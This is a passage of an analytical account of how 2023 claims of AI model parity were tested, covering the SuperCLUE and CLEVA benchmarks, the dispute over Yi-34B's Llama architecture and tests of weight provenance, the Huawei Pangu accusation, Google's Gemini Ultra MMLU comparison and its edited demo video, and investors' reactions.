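While C-Eval's leaderboard was filling up, other testers in China tried to make benchmarks that were harder to game. The CLUE group and Westlake University published one, *SuperCLUE*, in July 2023. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in the paper that people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so a good exam score may be a poor guide to which chatbot they would prefer.

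The benchmark had three parts. The first was a voting site where users put a question to two anonymous models and chose the better answer, which produced about 9,900 votes. The second was a set of 600 open questions covering ten kinds of task, such as role-play, coding and small talk. Half of them were follow-ups to an earlier question. The third was a set of multiple-choice versions of the 300 opening questions, which GPT-3.5 wrote and people corrected, so that the team could compare the two formats on the same material.

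GPT-4 judged the answers to the open questions by comparing each model's answer with ChatGPT's. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won or tied.

| Model | Multiple choice (correct) | Open questions (won or tied against ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.7 | 94.6 |
| MiniMax | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Ernie Bot | 56.7 | 50.5 |
| Spark 1.5 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7 | 36.5 |
| 360 Brain | 56.4 | 23.9 |
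| Ziya-13B | 56.7 | 22.0 |

On multiple choice, the six Chinese models in the table score within five points of one another, and with 300 questions much of that spread could be chance. On open questions, where a model has to write an answer, they range from 22% to 58%. Ziya-13B and Ernie Bot got the same multiple-choice score, but Ernie Bot scored more than twice as high on the open questions.

Xu and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice scores alone do not reflect what users prefer, but their evidence from the votes is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The correlation between multiple-choice scores and votes was fairly high, at 0.80, but not statistically significant, because only five Chinese models had both kinds of score. Open questions with follow-ups reached 0.90, and a mixture of the two reached 0.94. However, the team chose the proportions of the mixture to fit those same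 five models, so it might do less well on others. Multiple-choice tests clearly failed to separate the Chinese chatbots, but it remained uncertain whether they also predicted users' preferences badly.

GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models being judged. A model may favour answers that resemble its own, as the Hong Kong team later suspected of its GPT-3.5 judge. Xu and colleagues had people mark some of the answers, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the win rates from human marking and those from GPT-4's marking. GPT-4 is therefore useful for sorting strong models from weak ones. But it was not on the voting site, so users' votes could not confirm its score of 94.6%. GPT-4 also led by ten points on the multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge, so its lead over the Chinese models is probably real, though the exact size is doubtful.

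### Fresh samples

In August 2023, *CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addressed leaks more directly. It named C-Eval as an example of a benchmark that hides its answers, and argued that the risk of accidental leaks is still high when the test is small and the training data is enormous. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Shanghai AI Laboratory built the platform, which combined 84 sets of questions containing about 370,000 items, about 34% of them new. Rewording the prompts and slightly altering the items expanded the collection to more than nine million queries.

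CLEVA drew a previously unused sample from this collection for each round of its leaderboard, so developers could not prepare for the exact test. Developers only had to provide API access. CLEVA ran the test itself, so they could not choose the prompts or hold back a bad result. In the first trial, the team tested 23 models on about 6% of the data, and GPT-4 had the highest accuracy.

The design fixed most, but not all, of the weaknesses of C-Eval's submitted entries. Two-thirds of the items came from existing public datasets, which models could already have trained on. The nine million queries were variations on the same 370,000 items, about 24 each, so a model that had seen one version would have an advantage on the others. Testing through an API also sends the questions to the developer, who could keep them. The team chose its sample sizes to give at least a 70% chance of ranking any two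 models correctly, so models with similar scores could easily be ranked in the wrong order. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also had a stake in the results because it was developing its own model, InternLM.

### The end of the leaderboard

C-Eval's team kept the test answers private for more than two years. On 26 July 2025 the team announced that it would stop maintaining the leaderboard, and published the whole test, including the answers. Developers can now score their models without uploading answers, and outsiders can check the open-weights models that were on the leaderboard in 2023. Outsiders can also reorder the options or reword the questions to look for memorisation. A high C-Eval score is much weaker evidence of capability for models trained since the release, because the answers are now as easy to collect as the questions.

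## 01.AI's Yi-34B and what published weights reveal

Checks for leaked questions work best on models that anyone can download. On 2 November 2023, the Chinese company 01.AI uploaded two such models, Yi-6B and Yi-34B, with 6 billion and 34 billion weights, to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, had begun assembling the company's team in March. On 5 November, Yi-34B was top of two leaderboards, according to Yicai Global's *Kaifu Lee's 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*.

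### The claim and the scores

01.AI announced that Yi-34B ranked first among open models on C-Eval and on Hugging Face's ranking of base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. The South China Morning Post reported that Hugging Face posted the evaluations for its own ranking. Those evaluations are grade 5 evidence, though the questions were public.

In a post that The Decoder reported, Lee wrote that China was behind in language models but that Yi "performs competitively at a global level". He did not claim parity with GPT-4. In the company's launch results, Yi-34B scored level with or well above Meta's Llama 2-70B, which is twice its size. 01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), gives a fuller set of scores for the base model.

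| Test | Yi-34B | Llama 2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English exams) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 83.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 81.4 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 83.7 | 53.3 | 55.5 | 71.0 |
| Common sense | 80.7 | 72.7 | 83.1 | 89.3 |
| BIG-bench Hard (reasoning) | 54.3 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Mathematics | 40.8 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 66.1 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 38.4 | 54.8 | 65.3 |

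Yi-34B beat Llama 2-70B on five of these seven tests, but lost by more than ten points on reasoning and by six on programming. It also beat GPT-4 on the Chinese exams, but 01.AI acknowledged a "huge gap" in reasoning, code and maths. The company took some scores from other publications and measured the rest itself. It warned that different prompts and ways of processing the answers could change results significantly. The MMLU score 01.AI gave for GPT-4 is 3.4 points below OpenAI's.

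Yi-34B could be tested without a data centre. At two bytes per weight, its 34 billion weights take up 68 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits, or half a byte, cuts that to 17 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. 01.AI found that this rounding lowered the chat version's five-shot MMLU score only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.4%.

The chat version also appeared on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. By 21 December it had a rating of 1,110, against 1,117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,243 for GPT-4 Turbo. On the Elo scale, this means users would prefer GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to Yi's about 51% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo's about 68% of the time. This is good evidence for 01.AI's claim that people liked Yi's answers about as much as GPT-3.5's.

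01.AI also advertised that Yi had ranked above GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. That result is less convincing because AlpacaEval also ranked Llama 2's chat version above GPT-3.5 Turbo, while voters on Chatbot Arena clearly preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Two renamed tensors

Soon after the release, Eric Hartford, a developer posting on Hugging Face as ehartford, pointed out that Yi used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". A tensor is a block of a model's numbers, and software uses its name to determine where to load it. Hartford called the model excellent and asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that tools written for Llama would work with it. Another user reported that one such tool needed little more than a translation of the two names, and noted that Yi had its own vocabulary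 (the list of words and word fragments it reads and writes), twice as large as Llama's.

Richard Lin, the Yi team's open-source director, agreed to change the names and explained that the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model* reported that the company denied intending to hide where the design came from. TechNode reported that the company gave Chinese reporters a vaguer answer, saying Yi drew on leading public results and the proven structure of GPT.

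Outsiders cannot verify Lin's explanation, but two new labels would have hidden little, since anyone could read the rest of the code. The stronger complaint was about credit. An AI entrepreneur in Hangzhou told the South China Morning Post that naming the source of a design is like citing a research paper.

Some users also thought 01.AI had broken Meta's licence. Hartford replied that the licence covered Llama's trained weights, not its architecture. Another user quoted the licence, which also covers Meta's code and forbids using any of the Llama materials to improve a rival language model. A Hugging Face representative then explained that the company's own code for running Llama-style models was not subject to Meta's licence, so adopting the standard names would not bring Yi under it. It remained unclear whether 01.AI had used Meta's code earlier. In its technical report, 01.AI later acknowledged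 that it had adapted Yi's code from a Llama implementation, but did not specify which one.

### Plan, numbers and answers

People in the dispute often confused three things that one developer can take from another: a model's architecture, its weights and the text it generates. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including how many layers there are and what each does. The weights are the numbers that training fills in. Training a new model on text generated by an existing model is called distillation, and a developer can do it without copying the architecture or the weights.

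| Borrowed | Evidence that would show it | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | the code and the settings file | 01.AI acknowledges it |
| Weights | numbers that match another model's too closely for chance | the critics on Hugging Face presented none |
| Answers | the other model's habits in the new one's text, or records of the training data | the weights cannot settle it |

01.AI says that Yi has Llama's architecture but is not a derivative of Llama, because it does not use Llama's weights. The company also thanked the Llama community for saving it work. Yi's technical report lists a few adjustments to the architecture, such as a memory-saving form of attention that Llama 2 used only in its largest model, and states that 01.AI trained Yi from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens.

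The shape of Yi-34B fits this account. It has 60 layers, each 7,168 numbers wide, and no Llama model that Meta had published had those dimensions, so nobody could have loaded Llama's weights into it without first resizing them. Yi-6B has the same depth and width as the smallest Llama 2, so its shape can't rule out reuse of Llama's weights.

Snapshots saved during training also give some evidence that Yi-34B did not start from Llama 2's weights. *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested such snapshots of Yi-34B and five other models. Scores on common-sense tests rose quickly over roughly the first 300 billion tokens and then levelled off, whereas a model that had started from Llama 2's weights should have done well from the beginning. However, some of the researchers had also worked on Yi, and the team announced plans to publish the snapshots of two other models but not Yi's.

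Comparing the weights directly would be better. Training starts from random numbers, and two runs that start from different ones end up with unrelated weights, even if the developers use the same architecture and data. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, based a statistical test on this. Each layer contains thousands of small calculating units, which can be reordered without changing the model's answers as long as their connections move with them. A model trained further from another one's weights keeps the original order, while an unrelated model's order would match it only by chance.

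The tester therefore makes, say, 99 shuffled copies of model A and measures how closely each copy, and the original, matches model B. If the two models are unrelated, the original has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest match. Zhu and colleagues ran such tests on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. Other developers had made 12 of these from Llama 2, including Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, came from Llama 2-70B.

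Someone who copied a model could shuffle its units before publishing, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second test that first matches up the units of the two models. Changing the vocabulary doesn't reliably hide copying either. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares the numbers that two models store for the tokens they share.

Anyone with enough computing power could run such a test on Yi-34B and Llama 2. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.0003 between two later models, Yi-1.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B, on a scale where related models scored at least 0.97 and unrelated ones up to 0.23. This is strong evidence that neither model came from the other, but it does not rule out a link between the original Yi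 and Llama 2.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is harder to prove. Zhu and colleagues' test cannot detect it, because they count models as independent if their weights have separate origins, so the evidence has to come from what the model writes. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that distilled models still have detectable fingerprints in their text, though rewording weakens them. But Zhang and Goldstein warn that models with different origins can also give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A developer may also collect chatbot text by accident, because the web is full of it.

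Unusual knowledge is stronger evidence of copying. When people suspected that the American model Llama3-V was copied from the Chinese model MiniCPM, they asked it to read rare inscriptions on oracle bones, a skill few models would have learned independently. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a more exact method that requires the original developer's training records. Meta could use it on a suspected copy of Llama, but outsiders would need Meta to release some of those records.

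### Was Yi built on American technology?

The New York Times covered the case in February 2024, under a headline that described China's AI industry as dependent on American technology. In the version that The Japan Times (2024) carried, it reported that "some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from LLaMA" and that Lee's company had then "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data".

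The first statement is correct if "technology" means the architecture and code. Most readers would probably take the second to mean that 01.AI had downloaded Llama and trained it further, as Mistral did to make Miqu. Neither the renamed tensors nor 01.AI's apology is evidence that 01.AI did this.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, published a rebuttal arguing that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. It traced the main differences between Llama 2 and the original 2017 Transformer to their inventors, none of whom worked on Llama. Google researchers contributed an activation function called SwiGLU and two forms of attention more efficient than the original. A Chinese company, Zhuiyi, contributed the method for tracking the positions of words. Several groups, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia, proposed changing the order of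 steps within a layer. All of this was public, so 01.AI did not need Llama to learn about it. Meta had withheld what a competitor would most have wanted, its training software and the details of its training data.

EleutherAI was right that sharing an architecture was ordinary practice and did not make Yi a modified Llama. But it went too far in concluding that Yi was no more "built on" Llama 2 than on models like Google's PaLM. 01.AI adapted a working Llama implementation, and its users got a large set of compatible tools. Neither would have been possible with PaLM, because Google never released it.

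Several of the components came from Google, which also gives the newspaper's headline some support. But Llama itself uses Zhuiyi's method, so the borrowing went both ways. The headline fits Chinese programmers who built products on downloaded models better than it fits 01.AI. When OpenAI cut off access from China in 2024, most of them turned to Meta's models, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen has since overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of open-weights models, DW reports.

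### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A dispute in 2025 did involve weights. On 30 June, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model work on each token. Four days after the release, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of making the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A developer can make a mixture-of-experts model by copying parts of an ordinary model several times and continuing the training, a method called upcycling.

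Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. In every layer, they measured how widely the numbers vary in each of the four matrices that handle attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another. This gave each model four curves from first layer to last. They calculated how closely one model's curves follow another's, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

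The method has done well in other tests. Yoon and colleagues found matching curves in a model that Alibaba was known to have upcycled, and Zhang and Goldstein found it 99.6% accurate on a benchmark of model ancestry. But correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training methods might produce similar curves without copied weights. Yoon and colleagues compared few models and did not estimate how often unrelated ones would reach a correlation of 0.927. They were also careless in places, giving the length of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

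TMTPost (2025) reported that the accusers also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Like Yi's tensor names, the notice is evidence about code. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the usual rules, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Its research division denied training Pangu from another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, but that an archived copy survived.

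The correlations are a good reason for suspicion, and far more evidence than anyone produced against Yi, but they are not proof. A test that calculates the probability of a chance match would be stronger. Huawei could also release snapshots from early in Pangu's training, which would show whether the model was trained from scratch.

### Training data and cost

Outsiders can learn much less from published weights about how a developer trained a model. 01.AI's technical report describes how the company filtered web pages and removed duplicates, but outsiders cannot recover the list of training documents from the weights. Scale AI tested Yi-34B's chat version on new maths problems and found no clear sign of contamination.

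Published weights also don't reveal cost. At the launch, TMTPost's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI Unveils Open Source Model* (2023) mentioned a 40% cost reduction, which nobody could check by downloading the model. Lee said that training and computing had put the company tens of millions of dollars in debt, but that doesn't show how much any one model cost.

A common rule of thumb, which Yang and colleagues also use, estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Yi-34B this is 6 × 34 billion × 3.1 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²³. A thousand chips that each performed 150 trillion operations per second would need 49 days, and chips half as fast would need 98. Outsiders can count the weights, but they have to rely on 01.AI for the number of tokens. To estimate the cost, they would also need to know which chips the company used, how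 efficiently they ran, what it paid for them and how many failed runs came first.

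## Google's claim that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4

On 6 December 2023, a month after 01.AI put Yi-34B online for anyone to test, Google announced Gemini, a family of models in three sizes called Ultra, Pro and Nano. Almost nobody outside the company could use Ultra, the largest. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote in *Introducing Gemini* (2023) that Ultra exceeded the best existing results on 30 of 32 widely used benchmarks. They also wrote that Ultra, with a score of 90.0%, was "the first model to outperform human experts" on the exam benchmark MMLU.

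The public could try only Pro, which Google put into its chatbot Bard the same day and opened to developers through an API on 13 December. Google limited Ultra to selected customers, partners and safety experts until 8 February 2024, when it opened the model to the public in a chatbot called Gemini Advanced (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). For those nine weeks, the claims about Ultra rested on grade 2 evidence, the tests that Google ran itself and published in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023).

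### The MMLU comparison

On its product page, Google put Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU beside GPT-4's 86.4%, but the two models were tested differently. GPT-4's score was the five-shot result OpenAI published in March, in which the model gives one answer to each question. Google tested Ultra with a new method it called "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought".

A chain of thought is a written-out line of reasoning that ends in an answer. For each question, Google had the model write 32 of them, with some randomness so that they could differ, and counted how many ended in each option. If the most common option's share was above a set threshold, Google used it as the model's answer. Otherwise, Google used the option to which the model assigned the highest probability when it answered without reasoning.

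With a threshold of 60%, B wins if 24 of the 32 chains (75%) arrive at it. If 13 arrive at B, 11 at C and 8 at D, B's 41% falls short, so the direct answer counts instead, even if it is C. Google chose a separate threshold for each model, using MMLU questions reserved for such adjustments.

Google also ran this method on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. The top row of this table comes from the main results in *Gemini* and the others from an appendix.

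| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote of 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Vote of 32 chains, with direct answer as fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 is ahead in the first three rows and Ultra only in the last. Google's headline compared Ultra's score in the last row with GPT-4's in the first. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) later cited this as an example of how developers make MMLU scores hard to compare, and noted that it "was not a controlled comparison".

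The size of GPT-4's lead under plain prompting is less certain than the top row suggests. OpenAI measured the 86.4% score on the base model. When Google tested the version available to customers, GPT-4 led by only 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie even with MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions.

In the appendix figures, Ultra scored 84.0% by answering directly, 85.0% by voting across its chains, and 90.0% by voting but falling back on the direct answer when the chains disagreed. On questions where the chains mostly agreed, voting raised the overall score by 6 points over answering directly (90.0 − 84.0). On questions where they disagreed, voting lowered it by 5 points (90.0 − 85.0), because the reasoning had often led Ultra away from a correct first answer. The fallback kept the gain and avoided the loss. For GPT-4, voting gained about three points over answering directly and lost none,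 so the fallback did not raise its score further.

The method is therefore a legitimate way to get more correct answers out of Ultra, and Google used it on GPT-4 too. But it suits Ultra's particular weakness, and it needs 33 answers to every question, while someone who typed a question into a chatbot would get only one.

The comparison with human experts is also fragile. The experts' score of 89.8% is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. Ultra's exact score was 90.04%, and its lead of 0.24 points is no larger than that score's standard error. With five-shot prompting, Ultra scored six points below the experts.

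In Google's defence, it described the method, printed both models' scores under both conditions and admitted in a footnote on the product page that earlier models' results "use different prompting techniques". Without those scores, critics could not have shown that the models' order reverses between the two conditions. Baidu gave its readers nothing comparable in October. But Google used GPT-4's older, lower score in its headline comparison even though it had measured GPT-4 at 87.29% with the new method. This raised Ultra's lead from 2.75 points to 3.64.

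### The other 31 benchmarks

Google claimed that Ultra had beaten the best earlier result, whichever model held it, on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Many people took this to mean that Ultra had beaten GPT-4 thirty times. Google's tables seem to include a GPT-4 score for only 18 of the 32 benchmarks, and Ultra is ahead on 17 of those. On the six video tests, Google compared Ultra with older, more specialised systems, except on one test of captions in Chinese, for which it listed no earlier result. For the five speech tests, Google described trials of Pro and the smaller Nano-1, not Ultra.

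Ultra's record against GPT-4 is still impressive, but most of its leads on text were small. These are the main text results other than MMLU.

| Test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K (school maths) | 94.4 | 92.0 | different |
| MATH (competition maths) | 53.2 | 52.9 | same |
| BIG-bench Hard (reasoning) | 83.6 | 83.1 | same |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 67.0 | same |
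| Natural2Code (programming) | 74.9 | 73.9 | same |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 82.4 | 80.9 | different |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 87.8 | 95.3 | same |
| WMT23 (translation) | 74.4 | 73.8 | same |

Ultra beat GPT-4 on five of the six tests where both models received the same number of examples, but its lead on four of those five was a point or less. Google wrote that the two models used the same prompting technique on GSM-8K, but its own table lists different ones. Ultra's score used the majority answer from 32 attempts, while GPT-4's was a five-shot result, helped by training on the benchmark's practice questions.

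Ultra's one clear defeat, on HellaSwag, may not be a fair result either. Google had kept the benchmark's material out of Gemini's training data. After a hundred extra training steps on web pages connected with HellaSwag's practice questions, Ultra's score rose to 96.0% with one example in the prompt, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. GPT-4's original lead could therefore come from similar pages in its training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

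The most informative tests use problems that neither model is likely to have seen. Google wrote the Natural2Code problems itself and kept them off the web, and WMT23 was new. Google also used 150 problems from American maths competitions held in 2022 and 2023. Ultra solved 32% of them and GPT-4 30%, a difference of about three problems. Ultra was slightly ahead on all three tests, which is good evidence that it had caught up with GPT-4 on text but weak evidence that it was better.

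The evidence on images is stronger. Ultra beat GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, on all eight image tests for which Google gave both scores, by between 0.6 and 5.2 points when each model gave a single answer. But Google sometimes chose the more flattering number. In the technical report's summary of MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, Ultra leads by more than five points, but its score there is based on the majority answer from 32 attempts. With one attempt each, Ultra scored 59.4% and GPT-4V scored 56.8%. Pichai and Hassabis used the 59.4% figure in the launch announcement.

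### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, soon showed that elaborate prompting could raise GPT-4's score above Ultra's. *Steering at the Frontier* applied Medprompt, a technique Microsoft researchers had developed for medical questions, to all of MMLU. Medprompt combines the answers from several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with twenty. The researchers then added simpler prompts, much as Google had, and used GPT-4's confidence in each answer to choose between them. This raised the score to 90.10%, ahead of Ultra by about eight questions in 14,000.

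Microsoft said the work took "just a couple of days". Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce it because OpenAI's public API did not yet provide the confidence scores. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* criticised both companies and suggested that Microsoft had published the post mainly to comment on Gemini.

More importantly, Microsoft also found that GPT-4, given simple prompts and no solved examples, scored 87.8% on HumanEval and 68.4% on MATH, far above the 74.4% and 53.2% that Google had reported for Ultra. Microsoft had tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whereas Google's HumanEval figure for GPT-4 came from OpenAI's March report. Ultra's biggest lead on text, on HumanEval, was therefore over a model that OpenAI had already improved. Microsoft's comparison was also uneven, because it compared GPT-4's scores under new prompts with Ultra's published scores, and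 nobody had tried new prompts on Ultra.

### The demonstration video

Far more people saw Google's launch video than read its tables. In the video, a presenter talks to Gemini while drawing, handling objects and performing tricks, and Gemini appears to watch and reply aloud in real time. Bloomberg then reported that Google had not made the video this way. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". It had not given Gemini live video or speech. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compared several scenes with Google's account of them.

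| Scene | What viewers see | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material after the presenter squeezes the duck | a still image, and a written note that the duck squeaks |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows the ball as the cups move | still images of each swap, and the ball's starting position |
| World map | Gemini invents a guessing game | written rules, with examples of a right and a wrong guess |

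*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post that Google published on the day of the launch, showed the kinds of prompt behind the video. For the cup puzzle, Google gave Gemini two worked examples of a swap before asking about a third. Chen acknowledged that Gemini did not always get this puzzle right and sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped. Gemini described a photograph of a fist as a person knocking on a door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when shown all three hand positions together with the hint "it's a game".

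These differences matter because a live assistant would have to do the work that Google's staff did. It would have to pick out the important moments in a continuous video, understand speech, and work out the task without hints or examples. Google's benchmark results suggest that Ultra was much less capable with video than the fluent conversation in the launch video implied. Given 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, Ultra answered 54.7% of the questions correctly on one multiple-choice test, which was a record.

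Google disclosed some of the editing. The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and its YouTube description said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Viewers had to click "more" to see the second notice and the link to Chen's post. Neither notice mentioned still images or typed prompts. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini", and a Google vice-president called it "completely real", as Fortune (2023) reported. The outputs may well have been real, but viewers could not have known what Google had asked the model to do.

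The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to speech and video, and how fast. Google agreed to unlist the video, which would remove it from search results, and to show it only alongside Chen's explanation. The watchdog closed the case in September 2024, nine months after the launch, without ruling on the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

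The video is grade 1 evidence, like Baidu's recorded sessions in March and the demonstration videos for Google's next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fortune (2024) reported that Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, implied to journalists that the 1.5 Pro videos might show the best of several attempts.

### What outsiders could test in December

Once the API opened, researchers could check Google's claims about Pro. Google had reported that Pro outperformed GPT-3.5, scoring 71.8% against 70% on five-shot MMLU. Between 11 and 15 December, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the company BerriAI tested Pro, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral's open-weights model Mixtral. AIPressRoom's *Google Gemini is not even as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2023), a repost of a VentureBeat article, gives the team's first MMLU scores.

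| MMLU prompt | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 64.12 | 67.75 | 80.48 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 60.63 | 70.07 | 78.95 |

Pro also did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo in general reasoning, maths, programming and carrying out tasks on websites. It did better than both OpenAI models at sorting words and at translation into 8 of 20 languages, and it beat Mixtral on every task. This grade 4 evidence contradicts Google's ranking of Pro above GPT-3.5, though the two models' scores were close.

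Pro's five-shot score was almost eight points below Google's own figure. Part of the gap may come from Pro's safety filters, which blocked some questions on subjects such as medicine and human sexuality. The team marked these as wrong. Pro also chose option D too often, which the researchers thought might mean that Google had not trained it much on multiple-choice questions. Google may also have measured MMLU on the base model, as OpenAI did, since it labelled some other scores, but not this one, as coming from a version trained to follow instructions. In that case both figures could be accurate, and the lower one would be the better guide to what customers got.

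The article's headline applied the result to "Gemini" as a whole, but the team had tested only Pro. In reply, a Google spokesperson said the company's own research showed Pro ahead of GPT-3.5 and Ultra ahead of GPT-4, and quoted the technical report's warnings about contamination. The spokesperson did not explain why the outside scores were lower. Nobody could run the same check on Ultra that month. Google was still fine-tuning it, so the model it released to the public in February was not exactly the one that produced the December scores.

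## Why companies announced parity, and why some played it down

On 7 December 2023, the day after Google announced Gemini, its parent company Alphabet gained more than $87 billion in market value, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rallies as Gemini Release Eases Fears Over AI Position* (2023). A gain like that gives a company reason to announce that it has caught up with OpenAI, but a motive doesn't make the claim false. Not all the companies that claimed parity in 2023 profited from it, and some people had reasons to emphasise how far behind they were.

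### Investors

Baidu's Hong Kong share price fell by 6.4% on 16 March, when Robin Li used recorded sessions to present Ernie, and rose by 13.8% the next day, according to Liu (2023) in *Baidu Shares Recover As Users Line Up to Test ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot*. The first day's fall cut the company's value by $3 billion, Taylor (2023) reported in *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut*.

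Baidu's shares recovered as a few users with invitation codes posted their own tests of Ernie (Baptista and Xue, 2023, *Baidu's Hong Kong shares rebound as users test ChatGPT-like Ernie bot*). One technology blogger with more than 2.4 million followers compared Ernie with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and said the gap was definite but "not insanely big". By the end of the second day, the shares were about 6.5% above their price before the launch. Investors seem to have wanted evidence that Ernie worked, and to have bought the shares even though testers still thought it was behind.

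On 27 March Baidu replaced a planned public launch for business customers with a closed meeting, and its shares fell by as much as 4.5% that morning, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*. In October Li made the much stronger claim that Ernie equalled GPT-4, and the shares fell by about 1.5% that day, Fortune reported.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Share price |
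|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Baidu presents Ernie with recordings | −6.4% |
| 17 March | Users post their own tests of Ernie | +13.8% |
| 27 March | Baidu closes a planned public launch | down as much as 4.5% |
| 17 October | Baidu says Ernie equals GPT-4 | about −1.5% |
| 24 October | iFlytek says Spark has passed ChatGPT in Chinese | about −10% |
| 7 December | First day after Google announces Gemini | +5.3% (Alphabet) |

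These figures don't allow for movements in the whole market or for other news that affects share prices. iFlytek's fall shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of one announcement. Its shares rose by the exchange's daily limit on the first working day after Spark's launch in May, according to a press release that the Australian news agency AAP carried. They peaked at 81.88 yuan on 20 June, according to CMGM's *iFlytek's Third-Quarter Net Profit Drops Over 80% Due to Large Model Investments*. Feng's *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news* reports that they closed at 46.7 yuan on 24 October, the day the company announced that it had kept its promise to overtake ChatGPT.

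TechNode linked the fall that day to an essay on one of iFlytek's tablets for schoolchildren. Social media users said the essay had called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution, but Reuters could not verify their account (*Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*). iFlytek had also reported on the evening of 19 October that its quarterly profit was down 82%, and Yicai Global linked a fall in the shares to that report (*IFlytek's Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks*).

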